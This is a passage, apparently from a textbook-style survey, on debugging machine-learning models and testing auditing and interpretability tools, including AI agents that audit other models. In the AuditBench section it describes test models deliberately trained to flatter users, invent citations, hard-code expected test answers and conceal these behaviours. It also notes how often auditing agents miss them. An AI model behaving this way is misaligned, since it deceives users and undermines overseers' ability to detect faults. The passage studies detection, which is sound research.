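The spread in the table is large enough to affect the conclusions. For Post-hoc CBM, reweighting alone averaged about four points higher than the full method, but that difference is small compared with standard deviations of 15 and 16. A team that ran CBDebug once could get a result far from 51.9%. Part of the variation may come from the students, two of whom judged each trained model. On Waterbirds, their average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches but 51.4% for Post-hoc CBM's phrases. Differences between training runs also contributed.

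A fairer comparison for PIP-Net is with methods that need no human feedback. Enouen and Galhotra tried two. The better one, which uses the course of training to estimate which pictures break the shortcut, reached 75.4%, about four points below the result with the students' marks.

#### Feedback from a language model

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, mark the phrases in Post-hoc CBM. On Waterbirds, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks and 51.9% with the students' marks. On the cats and dogs, the figures were 87.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks and 89.3% with the students'. Neither difference is convincing, given the spread between runs.

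The language model marked more concepts than the students did, and removal alone then cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%. Its task, rejecting anything that was not a physical part of the object, was also easy to state in a prompt. A person's knowledge would matter more if, for example, some backgrounds were legitimate evidence.

Because the automatic marks took little effort to produce, the researchers could try two more datasets. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. For skin lesions, a score on which guessing gives 50 rose from 39.3 to 58.0, a large improvement that still left the repaired model only a little better than guessing.

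### Checking the repair

The first check uses examples from the slice that prompted the repair, but only ones that played no part in choosing or tuning it. Running the old and new models on the same examples makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the new detector finds 40 snowy signs that the old one missed but misses 25 that the old one found. McNemar's test, which the study of hidden biases applied to edited inputs, gives a statistic of (40 − 25)² ÷ (40 + 25) ≈ 3.5. If the two detectors were equally good at finding snowy signs, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

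The developer should look at accuracy on the slice as well as the performance gap. If accuracy on snowy signs stays at 60% while overall accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20 even though the model has got worse.

Other slices need the same comparison, including those on which the model already performed well. Nushi and colleagues simulated fixes to individual components, and some of these made satisfactory captions worse. Repairing the hair-colour classifier lowered its average accuracy. A repair can also overcorrect. The repaired toxicity classifier came to treat "christianity" as a sign of harmless text, which a test for the original bias alone would not reveal.

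A repair can be worth keeping even if it lowers overall accuracy. When a model loses a shortcut that still works in the test data, its score on that data should fall, as it did for the classifier of Christian and atheist posts. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues could see the benefit of the repair only because they had web pages from outside the original collection. A developer also needs outside data, such as records from another hospital or another season, to tell whether the score fell because the model lost a shortcut or because it became worse at the task.

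To check whether a new shortcut has replaced the old one, the developer can reread the list of important concepts and look for any related to the deleted ones, such as "bamboo" after "forest". This finds only shortcuts that have a name on the list. A more general test measures how often the output still matches the unwanted signal on balanced examples, as Marks and colleagues did with gender. If balanced examples are unavailable, the developer can swap the backgrounds in a few hundred pictures and count how many answers change. The model needs another round of repair if "forest" is no longer on the list but the answer still changes when a duck's background is switched from a lake to a meadow.

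## Giving the inspection to an AI system

Swapping the backgrounds in a few hundred pictures checks one suspected shortcut. A model may have dozens of suspected shortcuts, and its developers may need to repeat every check for each new version. Language models already do single steps of this work, such as marking concepts for CBDebug or writing the critiques used to build a list of issues. An AI agent can carry out the steps in sequence by querying the model, forming a hypothesis, choosing the next test and writing a report. The person then starts from that report instead of from unsorted errors.

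*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called CHIVE. It collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

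In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly treated the first number as the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. When it kept the names but removed the rest of the program, the mistake remained. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake. An investigation like this costs $1 to $2 in usage fees.

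It is hard to measure how often an AI inspector is right about a model's natural mistakes, because nobody knows their causes in advance. Researchers therefore usually plant flaws themselves and test the inspector on those.

### Finding a planted flaw

The researchers train a model to have a known flaw and let an agent investigate it without telling the agent what the flaw is. They repeat this with an extra tool and compare how often the agent names the flaw with and without it. Human teams can do the same investigation only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time.

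In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or "solving" impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. Each behaviour has four models, two trained on conversations that demonstrate it and two on 40,000 documents that describe it. Further training, by either a weaker or a stronger method, made the models unlikely to admit the behaviour when asked.

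The agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the test model. After a fixed amount of work, it gave ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, since a developer would have to check all ten. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each test model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
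|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with inputs from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the test model plain text to continue, without the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its answer. All three helped a great deal when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs and returned the results together, but none helped when the agent had to think of the inputs itself.

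One test model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered this favouritism. With user sampling, the test model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 15 of 16 with another.

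The best tool's 58% is an average over very different cases. On models trained on documents, text completion with varied inputs succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because it has them produce the kind of text they were trained on. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against admitting the behaviour, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

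Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest test models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training. Even where the tools helped, prompting could do at least as well. For example, one model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. Features from a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs, and prefilling with varied inputs raised it to 15.

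### When the first reader is a model

The AuditBench results suggest that an inspection tool still needs to simplify its output for a language model, even though the model can read thousands of lines without getting tired. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of tools that read internal activity too long and noisy for the agent. They had to filter it in several stages, for instance by keeping only the places in a text where the active features shared a theme.

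Irrelevant material also distracted the agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the test model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the agents without them almost never raised. Something similar happened to the people who estimated apartment prices with a clear model's weights on the screen, although the agents had no trouble with the amount of text itself.

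Relevant evidence did not always lead agents to the right description either. On the model that wrote in the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents called it sycophancy. The students who named groups of missed giraffes made a similar mistake, choosing the wrong words with the examples in front of them.

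When an AI system inspects a model, a simple summary helps mostly by being relevant. Cutting a list from fifty features to ten may do little if the ten are unrelated to the fault, and a long, varied set of inputs and outputs can still be useful.

### False reports in an audit of clinical models

The AuditBench scores do not penalise wrong guesses, which matter a lot to the person who has to check them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) counted both the flaws an agent found and the problems it reported wrongly.

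They trained eight models on data from a large trial of stroke patients. Each model uses 25 facts, such as age and blood pressure, to predict how a patient will be six months later. Its output is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model $f$ by adding a function to this output:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

In the first copy, $\delta=-1$ for a group of patients who share two or three properties. If the original model gives one of them a risk of 50%, the flawed copy gives 27%. The second copy reverses a known risk factor by setting

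$$\delta(x)=-2\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value. If an irregular heartbeat adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the original, it subtracts 0.5 in the copy. The third copy adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as a certain age.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. It could run code that sent made-up patients to the clinical model and returned the predictions, but it had no access to the clinical model's internal workings. It audited each of the 32 models three times and typically took 16 minutes.

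GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed factors. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the result is effectively based on 24 flaws, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24, and none of its reports failed their checks. The comparison favours the script, because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the prompt for GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds to report. The study therefore doesn't show how well an agent finds flaws that nobody has thought to look for, and the main reason to prefer an agent to a script is that it might find them.

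#### Problems that failed the check

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them on the models. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, enough to move a risk of 50% to 56%. Of the problems checked, 60% failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

Most of the failed reports had some basis in the model's behavior. Of the 655 that failed, 412 described something real but smaller, nearly always a small step in a model whose predictions move in steps. The median step would raise a risk of 50% to 54%. Another 79 held for some patients but not on average. The program could not find the remaining 164 at all, which is 15% of the reports it checked. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the exact split deserves less weight than the overall failure rate.

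The order of the list helped only when the model had a serious flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first. On the models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem. The first problem on the list passed the check in 6 of those runs, and in 11 the program could not find it. A person who reads only the first item will often see a real problem if the model is badly flawed and a false one if it is sound, without knowing which kind of model they have. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test every reported problem on the model before a person sees it.

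GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each clinical model. Its formulas matched the models more closely than an analyst's did, with an average $R^2$ of 0.976 against 0.959, where 1 is a perfect match. But they were longer, typically with 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. A doctor could not take in a formula of either length at a glance, but another program can calculate with 128 terms as easily as with 42.

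### Translating internal activity into text

An AI inspector might do better if a model's internal representations were translated into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that the original model computes at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

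Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original checks the description indirectly, because the second copy cannot rebuild the activation from a description that leaves out too much. But the training does not directly reward true statements, so a description could give the second copy enough information and still contain details that mislead a human reader.

Agents given these descriptions outperformed agents without them when auditing a model with a planted flaw. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions also helped researchers find the training data behind an unintended flaw, which made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

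Karvonen and colleagues tested the same kind of tool on natural behaviour from CHIVE. A language model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a tool that reads internal activity. The score is the chance that an edit that did substantially change the behaviour received a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

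| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With answers to questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With text descriptions of activations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But of the 479 behaviour-changing edits that Karvonen and colleagues checked for this, only 3 had descriptions saying that one caused the other.

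The descriptions could also mislead the predictor about the cause of a behaviour. A user asked Gemma about the goals that people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The text descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

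In practice, a developer who can query the model should just try the edit. The predictors were not allowed to, because they had to predict its result. The finding matters more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey considers text translation promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

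### Why planted flaws may be easier or harder to find

The same kinds of tools helped on planted flaws and failed on natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour tends to leave traces of it throughout the model's activity. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an agent can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the prompt mentions it. With a natural mistake, such as the one about "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place and it is hard to work out which of many ordinary details mattered.

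Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published test models that had learned hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models scored 86% as high as the original model on ordinary chat, and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model favours partway through its calculation, also became better at revealing the rule where general knowledge and chat improved most. Damage to a test model may therefore make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, while traces of narrow training make it look better.

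No simple correction is available. In a second set of test models, with planted biases in medical decisions, the relationship depended on the bias. Models that chose lower doses for Asian patients revealed more about the bias if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models that favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. Something else about the training could explain these correlations.

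Developers can make test models more realistic by blending the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

The flaw has its full strength at $q=1$ and is gone at $q=0$. One model's age bias was as strong at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, but too weak for a test at 0.6 and below. Lowering $q$ also brought the model's medical accuracy back towards the original's. Blending reduces the damage, but the flaw is still one that somebody chose and trained into the model.

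### What is left for the person

The person still has to decide what counts as a fault. GPT-6 Astra could measure a step in predicted risk at a certain age, but a doctor would have to judge whether the step has a good medical reason. The AuditBench agents could also find odd behaviour that the original Llama model already had, and somebody would have to decide whether it mattered.

For everything else, the person's job becomes reviewing claims. A claim is easiest to review when it is one sentence with its evidence: the edit that tests it, the rates before and after, and a rival explanation the agent tried and rejected. The claim about the misread function includes all of these, so a reader can check that the edit changed only the parameter names and can repeat the edit on a different function.

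A fluent explanation without such evidence can be convincing but wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its written reasoning it described the show as a big hit. Anyone who knows the show would probably have accepted that explanation, but when CHIVE's agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

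Training a model to explain itself does not remove this danger. Karvonen and colleagues used tens of thousands of CHIVE's investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effects of edits but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. They also found no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself, since a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

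An agent's stated confidence is not much help either. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to find unexpected relationships in the clinical models and estimate the probability that each would hold in later patients. Of 601 relationships, 11% held, compared with 6% of random pairs, and the stated probabilities only weakly separated those that held from those that didn't. When a program first discarded the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the remainder held, about the same as the 30% for a simple statistical scan.

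An agent's report that it found no problems needs checking too. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, none of the agent's ten guesses was right in 42% of runs. Before trusting an agent to clear a model, a team should plant a few flaws of the kind and size it worries about and see whether the agent finds them.

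## Testing whether a tool helps the people who use it

A team can test a tool for human engineers in much the same way, by planting a flaw and seeing whether the engineers find it. Many published evaluations measure something easier to measure, such as whether people like the tool. The table ranks the possible results from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
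| People like the tool | Whether they learn anything true from it |
| People can predict the model's outputs | Whether they notice when an output is wrong |
| People name a pattern in the errors | Whether the pattern holds on new data |
| People name a true pattern | Whether knowing it leads to a better model |
| People repair the model | Whether a simpler method would have worked as well |
| People repair the model at a lower cost than with the simple method | Whether other teams and models would benefit too |

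A tool that does well on one test may not do well on another. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, the people who could best predict a model's output were no better at catching its large mistakes.

To work through the last row, suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to write a hypothesis and two hours to test it. In the study of slice discovery by Johnson and colleagues, 35% of hypotheses from random errors were correct, compared with 73% of those from Domino. Finding each true hypothesis therefore takes an average of 2.25 ÷ 0.35 = 6.4 hours with random errors and 2.25 ÷ 0.73 = 3.1 hours with Domino. If Domino takes 16 hours to set up, the time saved exceeds the setup time after about five true hypotheses, or later if several of them describe the same fault.

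### Four votes for a tool

*HiBug2* contains both weak and stronger evidence about its tool. In its user study, four machine-learning practitioners looked for error slices in a classifier of bear species, using HiBug2 and an earlier tool called HiBug. When asked which tool they preferred, all four chose HiBug2 on every criterion: the coherence of the slices, their coverage of the failures, their usefulness, and the overall experience.

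HiBug2 won all sixteen votes, but only four people voted, and someone who finds one tool more pleasant may favour it on every question. If each person had picked a favourite by tossing a coin, all four would have picked HiBug2 one time in sixteen. The study also didn't check whether the slices the participants found were real.

A separate experiment retrained the classifier with 500 extra images. Accuracy was 78.0% before retraining, 81.7% with randomly chosen images, 83.2% with images selected by HiBug and 83.9% with those selected by HiBug2. More than half of the gain came from having more data. The test set had only 250 images, so HiBug2's lead over HiBug amounts to about two images, averaged over five runs. The result was more convincing for object detection, where the score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with HiBug2 and to only 0.655 with random images. Software chose the images in both tests,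 so neither shows whether a person who read the slices would have repaired the model better.

### Studies with planted bugs

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes four designs for testing explanations, each of which requires a model with a known bug.

1. Identify and trust: people see a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations. They say what is wrong with its reasoning and whether they would trust it.
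2. Model comparison: people see explanations from two models with similar accuracy, only one of which has the bug, and choose the model they prefer.
3. Identify and improve: people suggest changes to the input features or correct the explanations. The researchers use this feedback to change the model and measure how much its test performance improves.
4. Data contamination: the researchers corrupt some of the training data, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels. They count how many corrupted examples people find and how much the model gains from correcting them.

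The third design is the most useful to someone choosing a tool because it produces a repaired model. The fourth can also produce one, but it covers only faults in individual training examples. The second is less useful because a person who guesses is right half the time, and a real team seldom has a bug-free copy of its model for comparison.

The choice of bug can make any of these studies too easy. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" at a random place in every positive sentence of a set of film reviews, and "video" in every negative one. Anyone who reads a few of those ungrammatical sentences will notice the problem without a tool. Idahl and colleagues made a subtler bug by removing every negative review that contained "movie" from the training data, which left only normal sentences. The resulting model scored 47.5% on test sentences containing "movie", about the same as guessing,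 which confirmed that it had learned to associate "movie" with positive reviews. Researchers need this check because a model may ignore a planted signal, in which case a participant who reports no bug is right.

Studies also overstate how useful a tool is when they show people only examples that contain the bug. The "movie" bug affected less than 3.3% of the sentences, so someone who read explanations for 20 random sentences would have less than a 50% chance of seeing it at all. A tool that explains individual predictions well may therefore be of little use unless it also helps people choose which predictions to examine.

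### Real users, real cases and real costs

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts doing their normal job. The analysts reviewed past purchases with known outcomes from a large online shop. The shop's model gives each purchase a risk score. Software approves most low-risk purchases and rejects most high-risk ones, and analysts review the uncertain cases in between. They can approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

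The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. The analysts saw only the purchase details in the first condition, and the details with the model's score in the second. Three other conditions added an explanation listing the six features that had most affected the score, according to LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. The last two added placebo explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

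The researchers measured the revenue that wrong decisions lost, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, their formula becomes

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{declined}}+3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{genuine}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{declined}}$ is the total value of the genuine purchases that analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of the frauds they approved, and $V_{\text{genuine}}$ is the value of all genuine purchases. Approving a $100 fraud costs the shop $300, which includes fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a genuine $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the customer may pay with another card. The 4 in the denominator accounts for the sale and the customer's expected future purchases. The researchers chose these values after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

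| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster, mainly because they escalated fewer purchases. The times include ten minutes for each escalation, so the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Yet the explanations would have looked helpful in a survey of the analysts' confidence,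 because the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

An earlier experiment in the same setting had a different result. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that analysts were more accurate with the score and explanations than with the score alone, but most accurate when shown neither. Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one, and analysts could not escalate. The earlier experiment also measured accuracy instead of money. At the realistic fraud rate of 15%, approving every purchase would be about 85% accurate, better than any row in the table, but would miss every fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

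The later experiment is also limited, because the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. They judged single purchases and did not debug the model. The experiment is more useful to a developer as an example of how to run a test than as evidence about debugging tools.

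The comparison between the second condition and the later ones is the part most worth copying. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking such a comparison. The five anaesthetists in that study did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither, so the predictions alone could have produced the whole benefit.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a second experiment, in which people matched papers to reviewers. Those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse choices, though most found the highlights helpful. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, worked better than standard explanations or no highlights. The participants were stand-ins for conference organisers.

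Because studies with people are expensive, Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening tools without them first. Researchers train a model on the information users would see and test whether it can find the right answer. If it can't, the information is probably not worth showing to people. Success is much weaker evidence that the information would help people, because software can detect patterns in heatmaps that people can't see.

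### A precedent from ordinary software

Research on ordinary software shows how much people's use of a tool can differ from what its designers assume. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested a tool that ranks lines of code by how suspicious they are, based on which lines run when tests fail. Researchers had usually judged such tools by how high the faulty line ranked, assuming a programmer would read down the list and recognise the fault on reaching it.

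In the main experiment, 24 graduate students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One made square blocks in a Tetris game rise instead of rotating, and the other was in a library that reads XML files. Each student used the tool for one bug and ordinary debugging for the other. The tool made no significant difference to the average time on either bug. Among the ten students who fixed both, those with the tool fixed the Tetris bug in about 9 minutes, compared with 14 for the others. The researchers picked out this group by its performance, so the finding is tentative. The tool didn't help even these students with the harder XML bug.

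Part of the reason is in the logs. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Several said they had abandoned the list for the XML bug after too many false leads. The faulty line was 83rd in that list, which is in the top 2% of the program but far down for someone reading line by line. The tool may have had one benefit that the times don't measure. Some students without it suppressed the symptom and left the fault in place, while none of those who used it to fix the bug did so.

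Xia, Bao and colleagues replied with a larger experiment in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*. They gave 16 real bugs from large projects to 36 professional developers, split into three groups of 12 that each received a different kind of help.

| Help | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the top 5 lines of the list | 98% | 11 min |
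| Fault in 6th to 10th place | 94% | 16 min |
| No list | 77% | 26 min |

The differences in time were all significant. However, Xia and colleagues made the ranked lists themselves instead of using a real tool, and they always put the fault in the top ten. Someone evaluating a debugging tool for models needs to know both how much a good list helps and how often the tool produces one, and this experiment measured only the first.

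### How many people a study needs

Small studies can easily miss a useful tool. Suppose a team wants to know whether people write more true hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups than from random errors. In the study of slice discovery, the shares were 49% and 35%. The usual formula for the number of independent hypotheses needed from each source is

$$n=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

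Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares. For a test at the 5% level, $z_1$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_2$ is 0.84. The calculation is

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.2275+0.2499)}{0.14^2}\approx 191$$

The study had 136 checkable hypotheses, or about 45 per source. With 45 per source, the chance of detecting a difference of this size is only about 27%, and the study could reliably detect only a much larger one, such as 35% against 63%. The lack of a significant difference between PlaneSpot and random errors is therefore weak evidence that PlaneSpot doesn't help.

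The formula also assumes that hypotheses are independent, but a skilled person tends to write several good ones. If each person uses one tool and writes $m$ hypotheses, the total number of hypotheses must be multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between hypotheses by the same person. With $\rho=0.2$, the team would need 77 people per tool writing four hypotheses each, or 51 writing twelve each.

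Having each person use both tools reduces the number of participants needed, because differences in skill then affect both tools equally. The study also needs varied slices, since testing a hundred people on the same four reveals little about how the tool would do on others. Few companies can spare 50 engineers, but a trial with six can still show that nobody understands the output or that the tool takes a week to set up. With so few people, a modest improvement in accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance.

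### What developers ask for

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked what people need from tools that trace an output back to training examples, as influence rankings do. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning, none of whom knew of such tools. They then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Respondents imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model, and adjusted a mock-up tool until it showed what they found most useful.

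People most clearly preferred to see groups of examples. Most research on these tools has measured the effect of removing a single training example, but in the survey nobody chose to see fewer than three. In 64% of cases people chose ten, the most the mock-up allowed. They said a group helped them check their idea about the error. Some also wanted the tool to group similar errors instead of explaining one at a time.

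People disagreed about what the tool should calculate. In 38% of cases they wanted to see the effect of removing examples, in 39% the effect of giving them more weight, and in 23% the effect of changing their labels. The choice often depended on what they thought had caused the error. For instance, someone who suspected that the data had too little variety wanted to add examples. People also wanted reliable results. The interviews suggested that developers mostly use explanation tools that need little setup.

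These are preferences, so they belong in the first row of the ranking. They are useful for deciding which tools to try. For example, a tool that can test only one kind of cause will frustrate a developer who suspects another. Some participants tried every setting and chose the one that improved performance the most, which suggests they too cared most about a better model.

### A protocol for a trial

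A team can compare a tool with the simple alternative in six steps.

1. Use the reading of random errors as the baseline. People should get the same data and the same amount of time with each method. If the tool adds explanations to a list of errors, include the list without explanations as a third condition.
2. Include both planted and natural bugs. Plant bugs like those the team has had before, and confirm that the model learned them. Add an old fault whose cause the team already knows, because planted bugs can be unusually easy to detect. One model should have no planted bug, to show how often people report problems that aren't there.
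3. Recruit the engineers who would use the tool, and give them models they haven't worked on. Each person should use both methods on different models, in random order. Don't tell them what kind of bug to expect, since people in the blinded shortcut study did better with a warning that a real developer wouldn't have.
4. Set a time limit and record the time spent on setting up. If someone doesn't find the bug, count the full limit. Leaving those cases out would make the worse method look faster.
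5. Have people write down their hypotheses, and test each one on holdout data without knowing which method produced it. Count the false hypotheses and the hours spent testing them. A tool that produces four true hypotheses and twenty false ones may cost more than it saves.
6. Repair the model from the hypotheses, with the same budget for each method, such as 500 new images. Retrain another copy with 500 randomly chosen images. Compare all the repaired models on new data, including data unrelated to the bug.

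Testing a retrained model on unrelated data can reveal side effects. In a small test in *HiBug2*, the researchers retrained a bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, but its accuracy on error slices that shared neither property fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.
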